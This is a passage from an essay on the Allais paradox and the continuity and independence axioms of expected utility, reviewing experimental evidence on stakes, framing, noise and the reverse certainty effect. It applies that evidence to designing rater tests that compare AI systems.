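No finite set of choices can refute continuity. The axiom says that some probability makes the mixture and the middle option equally good, and an evaluator can test only finitely many probabilities. Andrews (2026) writes in *Revealed Rationality* that continuity conditions "have no content for finite collections of options." For example, suppose a rater prefers P to the mixture of E and O when the share of O is one in 100, one in 10,000 and one in a million. If E has a utility of 100 and P has a utility of 80, any utility for O below about −20 million is consistent with all three answers. If she also prefers P at one in a billion, a lower utility for O is consistent with that too.

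Lim and Strzalecki (2026), in *Axioms and Anomalies with Finite Data*, set out a complete test of expected utility for finite sets of strict choices, which the decision theorist Peter Fishburn proposed in 1975. For each choice, we subtract the probabilities of the rejected lottery from those of the chosen one. Some utility function fits the choices exactly when no weighted average of these differences is zero for every outcome. For the Allais answers, listing the outcomes as 500 million, 100 million and nothing, the differences are:

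- A minus B: (−0.10, 0.11, −0.01)
- D minus C: (0.10, −0.11, 0.01)

Their plain average is zero throughout, so no utility function fits. The test has no separate step for continuity, and it doesn't need one.

A list of questions can catch a model, or a person, giving contradictory answers, but it can't show that no mixture would have been acceptable. This limits what studies such as *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), which includes continuity among the four axioms on which it evaluates language models, can establish. An evaluator can ask a rater outright whether she would accept any failure rate at all. If she says no, that is some evidence of zero tolerance, though people don't always act on such principles.

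Continuity is easier to confirm. In *Independence and indifferent points imply continuity*, Bauch (2024) proves that if a person satisfies independence over three possible outcomes and finds two different lotteries equally good, continuity holds everywhere. Those two lotteries fix one indifference line in the probability triangle, and independence requires parallel lines across the rest of the triangle, so her preferences cannot jump. With four outcomes, she has to find three lotteries equally good that do not lie on one line. A rater who says that a 0.2% failure rate makes E exactly as good as P therefore satisfies continuity for those three outcomes, provided that she satisfies independence. The Allais answers are a reason to check independence first.

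### Tiny risks of disaster for small gains

Philosophers have argued about continuity mainly using examples of death and ruin. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz discuss one from Larry Temkin, in which a person's possible incomes run from over a million dollars a year down to nothing in one-dollar steps. A good enough chance of gaining a dollar seems worth a small risk of losing one. But many people feel that if they are already rich, no chance of an extra dollar is worth any risk of losing everything.

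A common reply is that people take such risks all the time: they cross busy streets to look for a bargain, and some don't bother with a safety belt. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz answer that this shows only that taking the risk can be reasonable, while continuity as a requirement of rationality implies that refusing it is unreasonable. They take more seriously the objection that someone who refuses every tiny risk may give up a great deal over a lifetime, even though all those risks together would still have been small. They reply that refusing once can be reasonable even if a general policy of refusing is not. This reply is less useful to someone choosing an AI system, because that single choice covers every request the system will answer and is therefore much more like a policy.

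They also prove that anyone who accepts small trade-offs all the way down such a series is committed to a large one. Take five answers, a to e, each slightly worse than the one before, with a excellent and e vile. Suppose that each answer in between is exactly as good as some gamble on its two neighbours:

- b is as good as a with probability p, otherwise c.
- c is as good as b with probability p′, otherwise d.
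- d is as good as c with probability p″, otherwise e.

We can replace d in the gamble for c with the gamble that is as good as d, and then replace c in the gamble for b with the result. It follows that b is exactly as good as a compound gamble whose best possible result is a, and which ends in e with probability (1 − p)(1 − p′)(1 − p″). If p, p′ and p″ are all 0.9, the chance of e, the vile answer, is one in 1,000. More steps make this chance smaller, but never zero.

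The proof assumes transitivity. It also assumes that replacing part of a lottery with something equally good leaves the whole lottery equally good, which follows from independence. The rater who finds all unusable systems equally bad already rejects independence, so she can avoid the conclusion. The rater with lexical preferences can't avoid it that way. She has to say that somewhere between mild rudeness and abuse there are two neighbouring answers, and that she would risk the milder one for better quality but never the other. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz suspect that the small trade-offs are the weak point, and compare the series to the ancient puzzle of how many grains make a heap. A company's content filter has to draw a line somewhere, but an answer just past the line need not be incomparably worse than one just before it.

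### Jumps at certainty

Some explanations of the Allais choices violate continuity. In Kahneman and Tversky's original 1979 prospect theory, people multiply the value of each outcome by a decision weight π(p) instead of by its probability p. *On rereading Savage* (2021) describes the Allais reversal as a discontinuity that occurs when a small change creates certainty, and notes that these weights can jump near 0 and near 1.

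Suppose the weight on an outcome approaches 0.9 as its probability approaches 1, then jumps to 1 when the outcome is certain. Suppose also that 500 million francs is worth 1, 100 million is worth 0.95 and nothing is worth 0. Any uncertain chance of 500 million is then worth at most 0.9, while 500 million for sure is worth 1. No mixture of 500 million and nothing is worth 0.95, so none is exactly as good as 100 million for sure.

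But the Allais answers don't require a jump. In this theory, choosing A over B means that [1 − π(0.89)] times the value of 100 million is more than π(0.10) times the value of 500 million. Choosing D over C means that π(0.10) times the value of 500 million is more than π(0.11) times the value of 100 million. Together they imply that

π(0.89) + π(0.11) < 1.

A smooth curve can satisfy this. If people squared every probability, the sum would be about 0.80, and anyone who valued 500 million twice as much as 100 million would choose A and D. A jump and a steep curve near certainty can both fit the same finite set of choices.

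People may still treat certainty as special. Andreoni and Sprenger (2010), in *Uncertainty Equivalents*, found that expected utility did well away from certainty but failed near it for about 40% of their subjects. They strongly rejected the probability weighting of prospect theory, and considered a model in which people have a direct preference for certainty. Such a preference can make an option's value jump when its outcome becomes certain. If a guarantee is worth 5 extra points, a system whose answers always score 98 is worth 103. A guaranteed 100 is worth 105, but any mixture with some chance of 0 instead of 100 is worth less than 100, so again no mixture matches the system that always scores 98.

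Such a bonus could also lead a firm to choose templates over a generator, even if failures did little harm. It would not affect a choice between two generators that both sometimes fail, because neither would receive the bonus.

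## How often people make the Allais choices

The best-known evidence that many people make the Allais choices comes from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper. They asked 72 people to imagine choosing between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Of these people, 59 took the certain 2,400. The second choice removed a 66% chance of 2,400 from both options, leaving a 34% chance of 2,400 or a 33% chance of 2,500. Only 12 people chose the 34% chance of 2,400.

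Incekara-Hafalir, Kim and Stecher (2020) point out in *Is the Allais Paradox Due to Appeal of Certainty* that these totals limit how many people can have chosen consistently. At most 12 people can have taken the safer option both times, and at most 13 can have taken the riskier option both times. So at most 25 of the 72, or 35%, gave answers that fit expected utility.

Later experiments rarely found so many violations. Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, reanalysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and concluded that the paradox is a fragile finding. An earlier manuscript by Blavatskyy and colleagues lists 83 experiments, in which the share of people who violated independence ranged from 5% to 74%.

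Both of those figures come from student samples. To study the general public, the economists Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller put Allais's questions to 1,426 members of a representative Dutch household panel, and published the results in 2012. One group imagined prizes of 1 million and 5 million euros, a second imagined prizes of 5 and 25 euros, and a third could actually win those small prizes. Huck and Müller also gave the same questions to 223 students in a laboratory. The percentages below are from Blavatskyy and colleagues' list. In the "reverse pattern", the opposite of the Allais pattern, people take the riskier option in the first choice and the safer one in the second.

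| Group and prizes | Consistent | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public, imaginary millions | 50.6 | 33.9 | 15.5 |
| Public, small imaginary prizes | 78.8 | 15.4 | 5.8 |
| Public, small real prizes | 74.4 | 18.5 | 7.1 |
| Students, imaginary millions | 64.3 | 28.6 | 7.1 |
| Students, small imaginary prizes | 94.9 | 5.1 | 0 |
| Students, small real prizes | 91.9 | 6.8 | 1.4 |

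The size of the prizes mattered far more than whether they were real. About half the public violated independence when the prizes were hypothetical millions, and about a quarter or fewer did when the prizes were small. The students responded similarly to the prizes but violated independence less often in every condition, by roughly 15 percentage points. Members of the public with more education, higher incomes or a job tended to violate independence less often, although education made no difference when the prizes were in the millions.

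An evaluator who recruits raters from the general public should therefore expect more violations from them than from students. Professional translators probably resemble the more educated members of the Dutch panel, but none of these studies tested translators.

### What raises and lowers the rate

The 83 experiments in the manuscript contain 9,152 pairs of answers. The Allais pattern was about three times as common as the reverse pattern when prizes were imaginary, but slightly less common when they were real. This comparison is hard to interpret on its own because researchers have almost never offered large real prizes, and because experiments also differ in their probabilities and how they present the options.

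Blavatskyy and colleagues used a regression to separate these influences. When the top prize was ten times larger, the Allais pattern was about 11 percentage points more common with real money and about 4 points more common with imaginary money (4.6 and 1.9 points per unit of the prize's natural logarithm). The pattern was also 13.5 points more common when the options were presented as plain lists of probabilities rather than in stages or as frequencies.

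How often people make the Allais choices also depends on how close the middle prize is to the top one. Kahneman and Tversky's subjects could gain only an extra 100 pounds by risking 2,400, so it is not surprising that most declined. The frequency also depends on how the riskier option divides its extra probability between the top prize and nothing. In Allais's problem, it offers ten extra chances of the top prize for each extra chance of nothing, and in Kahneman and Tversky's it offers 33. When the division is even, the reverse pattern tends to be more common.

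Individual experiments help show the size of these effects. John Conlisk gave students the original problem with hypothetical prizes in the millions, presented either as a list of probabilities or in three steps. Chinn-Ping Fan used small real prizes, keeping the top prize the same and setting the middle prize at either 90% or 20% of it. Blavatskyy used an even division in his own 2013 experiment.

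| Experiment | Allais pattern (%) | Reverse pattern (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conlisk, list of probabilities | 43.6 | 6.8 |
| Conlisk, three steps | 10.8 | 17.0 |
| Fan, middle prize 90% of the top prize | 27.2 | 10.4 |
| Fan, middle prize 20% of the top prize | 4.0 | 7.4 |
| Blavatskyy, even division | 4.3 | 44.3 |

In Blavatskyy's experiment, people first chose between getting the middle prize for certain and a gamble with a 25% chance of the top prize, a 50% chance of the middle prize and a 25% chance of nothing. They then chose between a 50% chance of the middle prize and a 25% chance of the top prize. Many people took the gamble in the first choice but chose the 50% chance of the middle prize in the second.

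The uneven AI system in the hospital example gives ten extra excellent answers for each extra failure, a ratio in the range where Allais found his pattern. If it gave only one, these results suggest that the opposite switch would be more likely. How an evaluator describes the systems could also matter. Raters who read a list of percentages may give more Allais answers than raters who first consider which prompt comes up and then how the system might answer it.

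In the common ratio version, how often people show the Allais pattern also depends on the experiment's design. Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reanalysed 14,909 observations from 143 designs in 39 articles. The pattern was more likely when the second choice scaled down the chances of winning by a large factor, and when the middle prize was close to the top one.

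### Raising the stakes a hundredfold

Economists have often argued that people would follow expected utility if enough money were at stake. Allais and Savage both expected higher stakes to make people violate it more often, because a guarantee matters more when the prize is a fortune. Gneezy and colleagues tested this in Kenya, where they could afford to offer real prizes worth several months' income.

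The 955 participants were students at two universities in Nairobi. The study used Allais's probabilities. The small prizes were 100 and 500 Kenyan shillings, or about $0.80 and $4, and the large ones were 10,000 and 50,000 shillings. The average participant earned about 13,800 shillings a month. The top prize was therefore worth between three and four months of the average income, or five months of the median income.

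Each participant who played for real money made only one of the two choices. If the researchers had asked both questions and paid one at random, the guaranteed prize would no longer have been guaranteed. Participants with imaginary prizes made both choices. The table shows the percentage who took the safer option in each choice and the difference in percentage points, calculated from unrounded figures.

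| Prizes | First choice | Second choice | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, imaginary | 27.5 | 10.6 | 16.9 |
| Small, real | 14.8 | 5.1 | 9.8 |
| Large, imaginary | 47.8 | 17.0 | 30.8 |
| Large, real | 56.0 | 31.8 | 24.1 |

If everyone maximized expected utility, the safer option would be equally popular in both choices, apart from chance differences between the groups. With real money, multiplying the prizes by 100 widened the gap in its popularity between the two choices from 9.8 to 24.1 points, a statistically significant increase. The median decision time also rose from 118 to 137 seconds, so haste is an unlikely explanation for the wider gap. Gneezy and colleagues argue that random error would have made the increase look smaller than it was.

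The gap is not the share of people who violate independence. People who take the safer option both times count equally in both columns, so they drop out when we subtract:

gap = share with the Allais pattern − share with the reverse pattern.

Among participants who imagined the large prizes, 38.4% gave the Allais pattern and 7.5% the reverse, so 46% violated independence, although the gap between the two questions was only about 31 points. With the large real prizes, each person answered only one question, so we know the gap but not the violation rate. The percentages for the two questions, 56.0% and 31.8%, are consistent with a rate anywhere from 24% to 88%.

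With small prizes, only 14.8% took the certain 100 shillings, so at most 14.8% could have shown the Allais pattern. Most of the others presumably saw little reason to turn down a gamble that paid 39% more on average. We can't tell from their answers whether they would have satisfied independence if the first choice had been harder.

Disappointment aversion, the theory that gives extra weight to outcomes worse than the lottery as a whole, can explain why stakes matter. Let r be the utility of the middle prize divided by the utility of the top prize, with nothing worth 0, and let disappointing outcomes count double as before. This person prefers the certain prize in the first choice if

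r > (0.10 + 0.89r)/1.01, which means r > 0.833.

She prefers the gamble in the second choice if

0.10/1.90 > 0.11r/1.89, which means r < 0.904.

So she makes the Allais choices only if r is between 0.833 and 0.904. Below that range she takes the riskier option both times, and above it she takes the safer one both times. For small sums, 100 shillings may be worth little more than a fifth as much to her as 500, which puts r far below the range. For life-changing sums, the first 10,000 shillings may matter much more than the next 40,000, so r could rise into the range even if her aversion to disappointment stays the same. Gneezy and colleagues show that the other leading alternatives to expected utility can also produce more Allais choices at higher stakes.

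The same calculation suggests that a very bad failure would not always lead to Allais choices between AI systems. The person switches systems when failure is bad enough to make a guarantee attractive, but not so bad that avoiding it outweighs the chance of a better answer in both cases. If a failed answer is worth 0, a good one 80 and an excellent one 95, r is 80/95, or 0.842, which is inside the range. If a failure is worth −10,000 instead, r is 10,080/10,095, or 0.999, and the person wants the steady system in both cases.

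The results for imaginary prizes are also useful to an evaluator who can't put real money or real patients at risk. Choices for large real prizes were closer to choices for large imaginary prizes than to choices for small real ones, although the difference in closeness was not statistically significant for the gap itself. People also underestimated how cautious they would be. In the second choice, 17.0% took the safer option when the large prizes were imaginary, but 31.8% did when they were real. Asking raters to imagine a failure with serious consequences is probably better than offering them a small bonus, but they may be more careful when the consequences are real.

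### Certainty or the fear of getting nothing

Allais attributed his paradox to the appeal of security, and Kahneman and Tversky called the extra weight on certain outcomes the certainty effect. But in Allais's problem, the certain option is also the only one that rules out getting nothing. A person who chooses it may be attracted to certainty itself or may just strongly dislike getting nothing.

Incekara-Hafalir and colleagues separated the two explanations by varying the shared outcome. In their main experiment, 96 people each made six choices between a safer and a riskier option. Both options gave an 89% chance of the shared outcome, which was $0, $5, $8, $10, $16 or $20. The safer option also gave an 11% chance of $8, while the riskier one gave a 10% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of nothing.

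The safer option is certain only when the shared outcome is $8, so someone who cares about certainty should choose it in that case and take the risk in the other five. Someone who wants to avoid zero should choose the safer option in every case except the first, the only one where it can pay zero. Thirteen people (14%) followed the zero-avoiding pattern exactly, nobody followed the certainty pattern, and 52% made choices consistent with expected utility.

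The researchers then used Allais's large imaginary prizes and added one choice in which the shared outcome was 8 million. Of 153 people recruited online, 20% followed the zero pattern and 7% the certainty pattern. When the lowest shared outcome was $1 instead of nothing, the zero pattern fell to 13%, about what random answers would produce. A one-dollar change also reduced the zero pattern in versions of the main experiment, from 14% to 3%.

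A further experiment with 198 people in Australia gave mixed results. In the common ratio version, 13% showed the Allais pattern and 7% the reverse when the lowest outcome was zero, but both shares were 11% when it was $1. In the common consequence version, the Allais pattern was no less common with $1 (24%) than with zero (21%). Aversion to zero explains some of the Allais choices better than certainty does, but it doesn't explain all of them.

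People violate independence on either explanation, but which systems benefit depends on the explanation. If people value certainty itself, the extra credit goes only to a system whose answers are all equally good, and few systems come close to that. If they want to avoid getting nothing, it goes to any system that never gives a useless answer, even if its answers range from adequate to superb. Given the $1 result, raters may also react much less strongly to a barely useful answer than to a useless one.

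### The reverse certainty effect

In many experiments on the Allais paradox, the researchers chose the prizes so that most people would prefer the certain option in the first choice. In Kahneman and Tversky's common ratio example, 80% took the certain 3,000. Someone who takes the certain option there can violate independence only in Allais's direction, so these experiments make the Allais pattern easy to find and give most people no opportunity to show the reverse pattern.

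In *A Systematic Test of the Independence Axiom Near Certainty*, Jain and Nielsen (2024) tried to remove this bias. They used prizes of $10, $20 and $30 and picked 45 lotteries spread evenly over the probability triangle. Subjects chose between a lottery and $20 for certain. They then chose between mixed versions of the same two options, each of which gave a 75%, 50% or 25% chance of the original option and otherwise paid $10.

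For example, suppose the original choice is between $20 for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of $30 and a 20% chance of $10. At the 50% mixture, the safer option has equal chances of $20 and $10, and the riskier one has a 40% chance of $30 and a 60% chance of $10.

The main test had 118 subjects, most of them undergraduates at Ohio State University. Each made 68 choices in random order, and the researchers paid one of them. Comparing each mixed choice with its original, Jain and Nielsen found:

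- After first choosing the certain $20, people switched to the riskier option in 15% of cases.
- After first choosing the risky lottery, they switched to the safer option in 39% of cases.

The second kind of switch, the reverse certainty effect, accounted for two thirds of all violations, and 81% of subjects made it at a higher rate than the Allais switch. The pattern that most directly suggests a love of certainty is choosing the safer option when it is certain and the riskier one in all three mixtures. Only about 3% of the sets of four related choices that included a certain option showed this pattern.

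The result was similar when the safer option was not quite certain, paying $20 with 90% probability and $10 or $30 otherwise. It also held in a separate group, with rates of 14% and 37%, when the researchers mixed both options with a lottery that gave all three prizes equal chances. When they lowered all the prizes by $10, so that the worst was zero, the rates were 19% and 33%. Aversion to zero therefore did not bring back the usual Allais result, at least with prizes this small.

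An online repetition of the main test with 95 new subjects had a less clear result. When one of the original options was certain, people switched after choosing it in 29% of cases and after choosing the risky lottery in 24%, the opposite order from the laboratory result. With the near-certain questions included, the two rates were almost equal. The reverse effect can therefore be larger, as it was in the laboratory, but it may not always be.

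These results and the older ones are easier to reconcile once we account for where people start. Suppose, purely for illustration, that Jain and Nielsen's rates of 15% and 39% apply to every question:

| Share who first choose certainty | Allais pattern | Reverse pattern |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 12% | 7.8% |
| 40% | 6% | 23.4% |

The same people would seem to confirm Allais on the first question and contradict him on the second. In practice, the rates also depend on how close the options are, and some switches will be noise. But the reverse effect was still larger when Jain and Nielsen allowed for how evenly each original choice divided people.

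A rater who shows the reverse effect might choose the uneven AI system on its own, accepting some failures in return for excellent answers. Behind an unreliable router, where failures are common, she might choose the steady system because she wants the best chance of getting anything usable. Averaged scores can't reproduce this switch either.

### Failures of consistency and dominance

The experiments so far test independence and mostly assume the other requirements of expected utility. *Ever since Allais* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) tested those requirements together with independence. Its 168 subjects, recruited from undergraduate classes at two Californian universities, each made 50 choices about how to spend a budget on three assets. One of three equally likely states would occur, and each asset paid out only in its own state. Prices changed from round to round.

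The researchers measured consistency with a score between 0 and 1 that reflects how much of the budget a subject seems to waste. Suppose she buys bundle X when bundle Y would have cost 90% of her budget, and in another round buys Y when X would have cost 95%. Each time she could have bought the other bundle and had money left over, so no utility function that values more money fits both choices. The contradiction disappears if we ignore alternatives that cost 95% of the budget or more, so her score for these two rounds is 0.95.

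Dembo and colleagues calculated three such scores for each subject, each with a stricter requirement:

| Requirement | Subjects scoring above 0.95 |
|---|---|
| Some utility function fits the choices | 63.1% |
| It also respects dominance | 28.0% |
| It also has the expected utility form | 16.1% |

One lottery dominates another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every prize level, and a better chance of reaching some. Because the three states were equally likely, a subject who bought 10 units of a cheap asset and 30 of an expensive one could have swapped the quantities and got the same lottery for less money. Buying more of the expensive asset therefore violates dominance.

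At the 0.95 threshold, 72% of subjects failed even without the independence requirement, and only another 12% failed because of the expected utility form. The average score was 0.875 with dominance and 0.852 with expected utility. For 85.1% of subjects, the loss from the first two requirements was larger than the additional loss from the third.

The test could detect violations of independence. When the researchers simulated subjects who chose at random but always respected dominance, only just over 20% scored above 0.9 for expected utility. But spending a budget across three assets on a screen is harder than choosing between two lotteries, and probably produces more mistakes. The prices were also random, not chosen to provoke the Allais pattern. The result means that dropping independence would explain little more of the behaviour in this experiment, but many people could still switch on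 Allais's own questions.

One AI system dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach every level of quality and more likely to reach some. Its average score is then higher on any scale that ranks the outputs correctly. A rater who prefers the dominated system has probably misjudged the two. When raters' direct verdicts disagree with the averages, an evaluator should consider this possibility before attributing the disagreement to a failure of the independence axiom.

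### What to expect from a pool of raters

None of these experiments asked people to choose between AI systems, so an evaluator can't assume that their percentages apply to such choices. An evaluator could reasonably plan for a mix of raters: many who are consistent, some who make the Allais choices, some who make the reverse choices, and some who contradict themselves in more basic ways. The Allais choices seem most likely when the stakes are high, most raters initially prefer the safer system, and the riskier one offers many excellent answers per extra failure. If raters initially prefer the riskier system, more of them may make the reverse choices.

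When people switch their choices in opposite directions, the switches can partly cancel in a vote. In one of Fan's experiments with imaginary prizes, 17.3% of 202 people showed the Allais pattern and 17.8% showed the reverse. More than a third violated independence, yet the share who took the safer option changed by only half a percentage point. A majority vote between two AI systems could be just as stable even if many raters changed sides.

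Even when most switches cancel out, the rest can change the result of a close contest. Suppose 52 of 100 raters prefer the steady system at first. If 20 of them switch to the uneven one and 15 others switch the other way, the steady system is left with 47 votes and loses its majority. The result depends on the net change, here five votes, which the total number of switches does not determine.

Whether a balanced pool of raters is adequate also depends on whose preferences the evaluation should represent. Such a pool may give a stable overall result, but if nearly all of a hospital's staff make the Allais choices, including raters elsewhere with the opposite preferences doesn't help the hospital.

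## Testing whether a departure is noise, mistake or preference

People often answer the same question differently when they see it again, so a rater who switches systems may not have a settled preference that violates independence. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues asked 115 students at the University of Zurich to choose between each pair of lotteries 11 times. The students gave the same answer all 11 times in 42% of cases, and every student was inconsistent at least once.

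A rater who gives the Allais answers may have made a random error, made a mistake she would correct on reflection, or given two answers she stands by. An evaluator can deal with random error by collecting more answers, and with mistakes by letting raters revise. If raters stand by their answers, the average score doesn't represent what they want.

### How random error can imitate the Allais pattern

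Consider Kahneman and Tversky's common ratio problem again. Suppose that for some person, getting nothing has a utility of 0, 3,000 has a utility of 88 and 4,000 has a utility of 100. The certain 3,000 beats the 80% chance of 4,000 by 88 − 80 = 8. When both chances are a quarter as large, the safer option is ahead by only 22 − 20 = 2. This person ranks lotteries by expected utility, but random error affects each answer. A common formula for this is

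P(safer) = 1/(1 + e^(−d/5)),

where d is the lead of the safer option in expected utility. The 5 sets the size of the error, and is an invented value here.

| | Lead of the safer option | Chance of choosing it |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | 8 | 83% |
| Second choice | 2 | 60% |

Without error, she would take the safer option in both choices. If the errors are independent, she gives the Allais answers 0.83 × 0.40 = 33% of the time and the reverse answers 0.17 × 0.60 = 10% of the time. Scaling down the chances made the difference between the options four times smaller but left the error the same size, so error changed her choice more often. For someone who prefers the riskier option by 8, the chance of choosing the safer one would rise from 17% to 40%, which looks like the reverse pattern.

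Economists disagree about whether this fixed-size model of error is a good one. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations*, object that error of a fixed size itself breaks independence. They also discuss a model in which the utilities of the prizes vary from moment to moment. If the utility of 3,000 is more than 80% of the utility of 4,000 at that moment, the person takes the safer option in either choice, so scaling down the chances doesn't change how often she takes it. In that model, taking the safer option more often in one choice than in the other counts against expected utility. But Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite a large body of psychological evidence that people make more errors when the options are close, which supports the fixed-size model. Raters probably make both kinds of error, so a good test should allow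 for both.

In the fixed-size model, the chance of choosing the safer option falls towards 50% but never below it. Among Kahneman and Tversky's subjects, the share choosing it fell from 80% to 35%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore propose counting a result as evidence against expected utility only if the majority choice changes. By this standard, 41% of the 143 common ratio designs that Blavatskyy and colleagues collected show the Allais pattern and 7% show the reverse.

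This standard works well if people have similar preferences, but it can fail in a mixed group. Suppose 65% of a group have the utilities above, and the other 35% value 3,000 at only 40, so they strongly prefer the gamble. With the same error formula, the share choosing the safer option falls from 54% to 43%. The majority choice reverses even though everyone ranks lotteries by expected utility. Raters could easily disagree this much about the difference in value between an excellent answer and a good one.

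### Asking for amounts instead of choices

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks*, tried to avoid the problem by asking people for valuations. For example, a researcher can ask what certain sum is as good as an 80% chance of $30, and then a 25% chance of what sum is as good as a 20% chance of $30. The second question divides both chances in the first by four, so expected utility requires the two sums to be equal. Someone who puts extra value on certainty would name a smaller sum in answer to the first question.

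If error raises and lowers both sums symmetrically, neither sum should be higher more often than the other. In an online experiment with 900 participants, McGranaghan and colleagues found no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference. They also gave the same participants paired choices and showed that noise could produce the usual pattern in people whose valuations revealed no such preference.

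Gneezy and colleagues reply that the stakes were small. Participants could win at most $54, only one in five was paid for one of 42 decisions, and the average incentive payment was $1.51. They also object that researchers collect valuations through a list of choices and pay out one at random, so a "certain" sum is no longer certain.

The average of people's valuations can also be misleading. Suppose someone's utility is the square root of the money she receives. An 80% chance of $30 has a utility of 4.38 and is worth $19.20 to her. If random error adds or subtracts 0.25 units of utility, her average valuation in the first task is $19.26. In the second task she receives the sum only a quarter of the time, so the same error changes the sum she names about four times as much, and the average rises to $20.20. Error alone produces this increase, which looks like a common ratio preference. Echenique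 and Tserenjigmid prove that under similar assumptions, error can produce almost any pair of average valuations. The bias in this example would make the effect easier to find, though, so it can't explain why McGranaghan and colleagues didn't find it.

People's preferences may also depend on how a researcher asks about them. *The Common Ratio Effect in Choice, Pricing, and Happiness Tasks* found that the most common choices followed the Allais pattern, whereas the most common happiness ratings consistently favoured avoiding risk. A valuation task may therefore change the preference as well as reduce the noise.

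Alós-Ferrer and colleagues asked only for choices, but used repeated choices and response times to separate preference from noise. People tend to decide faster when they have a strong preference. The researchers inferred that a student preferred the safer option only if the student chose it at least as often as the riskier one among answers given within one second, within two seconds and within every other cutoff. The same rule applied to the riskier option. Under fairly general assumptions about error, any model that fits such answers must give the preferred option a higher utility.

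This method revealed a preference in 89% of cases. In the three common ratio problems, between 9% and 14% of students preferred the riskier option when the safer one was certain, and between 52% and 65% did when neither was. In two of the three common consequence problems, the share rose from 37% to 52% and from 34% to 53%, and in the third it hardly changed. The students earned only about 22 Swiss francs on average, so small stakes can't fully explain the valuation experiment's result.

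This is good evidence that some people have Allais preferences and aren't just answering at random. But the method is hard to use with raters who read the outputs, because the length of an output affects how long a rater takes to answer.

### Which questions can reveal a violation

A computer program that checked each von Neumann-Morgenstern axiom against a person's answers to Allais's original problem would find no violation. Lim and Strzalecki explain that independence only links a choice between two lotteries to a choice between mixtures of those same lotteries. Both of Allais's choices are between mixtures of the same two basic options, 100 million francs and a 10/11 chance of 500 million, but the person was never asked to choose between those two. Independence therefore holds only because no pair of these answers can test it, even though no utility function fits them.

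Lim and Strzalecki propose a stronger condition that applies directly to the answers. Like Fishburn's test, it uses the differences in probability between the two options in each choice. If the differences in one choice are a positive multiple of those in another, a person who ranks options by expected utility must choose the corresponding option in both.

Randomly drawn questions almost never have this property. The largest collection of choices between lotteries, choices13k, uses random prizes. A person's choice between $17 for certain and a 60% chance of $41 constrains the utilities of those two sums. If the next question is about $23 and $58, we can pick two more utilities to fit whatever the person answers. Lim and Strzalecki prove that when prizes come from a continuous distribution, some utility function fits every possible set of answers with probability one. Real prizes are rounded,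 but still none of the 4,741 people they examined could have violated expected utility, whatever they chose.

The data can still reveal other problems. If we also require that people prefer more money to less, 2,035 of these people faced questions on which they could have violated the theory, and 414 did. But neither a researcher nor a machine-learning model trained on choices13k can find the Allais pattern in it. An archive of comparisons between AI systems has the same weakness if each comparison involves new outputs, and in either case more data of the same kind would not help.

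Carefully chosen questions can also solve the problem of noise. Lim and Strzalecki change the riskier option in Kahneman and Tversky's first choice from an 80% chance of 4,000 to a 20% chance of 4,000, a 75% chance of 3,000 and a 5% chance of nothing. The second choice stays the same. In both choices, moving from the safer option to the riskier one now has the same effect:

- the chance of 4,000 rises by 20 percentage points
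- the chance of 3,000 falls by 25 points
- the chance of nothing rises by 5 points

For the person who values 3,000 at 88 and 4,000 at 100, the first choice is now between 88 and 86, and the second is still between 22 and 20. The safer option leads by 2 in both choices, so she picks it 60% of the time in each. Someone who values 3,000 at 40 prefers the riskier option by 10 in both. Since the gap between the options is the same in both choices for each person, a mixed group should also split the same way in both, apart from sampling error. This also holds if the error comes from utilities that vary from moment to moment.

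In the common consequence version, moving from A to B changes the chances by the same amounts as moving from C to D, so the difference in expected utility is the same in both choices. Error that depends only on that difference therefore can't explain the gap between the two choices in the Kenyan experiment, which used Allais's probabilities.

### A test for raters

An evaluator can keep the same percentages and replace the money with answers. In the average scores below, a failed answer counts as 0, a good one as 80 and an excellent one as 95.

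| | Failed | Good | Excellent | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair one, safer system | 0% | 100% | 0% | 80 |
| Pair one, riskier system | 5% | 75% | 20% | 79 |
| Pair two, safer system | 75% | 25% | 0% | 20 |
| Pair two, riskier system | 80% | 0% | 20% | 19 |

The evaluator randomly assigns each rater to one of the pairs, asks which system they would rather use, and compares the share of raters who choose the riskier system in each pair. If raters rank systems by expected utility, the shares should be about equal, whatever their utilities are. A larger share in pair two is the Allais pattern, and a smaller share is the reverse.

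All the percentages are multiples of 5, so she can also show each system as a set of 20 answers. In pair one, raters would see 20 good answers from the safer system, while the riskier system's set would have 1 failed, 15 good and 4 excellent answers. She should use the same format for both pairs, because the way researchers present lotteries affects how often people make the Allais choices.

To estimate how many raters she needs, let p₁ and p₂ be the shares she expects to choose the riskier system. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number per group is roughly

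n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₁ − p₂)².

If the shares are 35% and 50%, this gives 166 raters per group, and a slightly more exact formula gives about 170, or 340 in total. The 15-point difference is similar to the changes that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found in two of their common consequence problems. To detect a difference between 40% and 50%, she would need almost 400 raters per group.

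It is hard to predict which way raters will switch. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reports valuations and choices by 2,102 online participants over a wide range of probabilities. With probabilities close to Allais's, there was a small effect in his direction. Where the two options differed, the riskier one gave some likelihood of the top prize, and the effect weakened and then reversed as that likelihood fell. It is about 91% in Allais's problem and 80% in the rater test, where the riskier system replaces 25 good answers with 20 excellent ones and 5 failures. The evaluator should therefore look for a difference in either direction.

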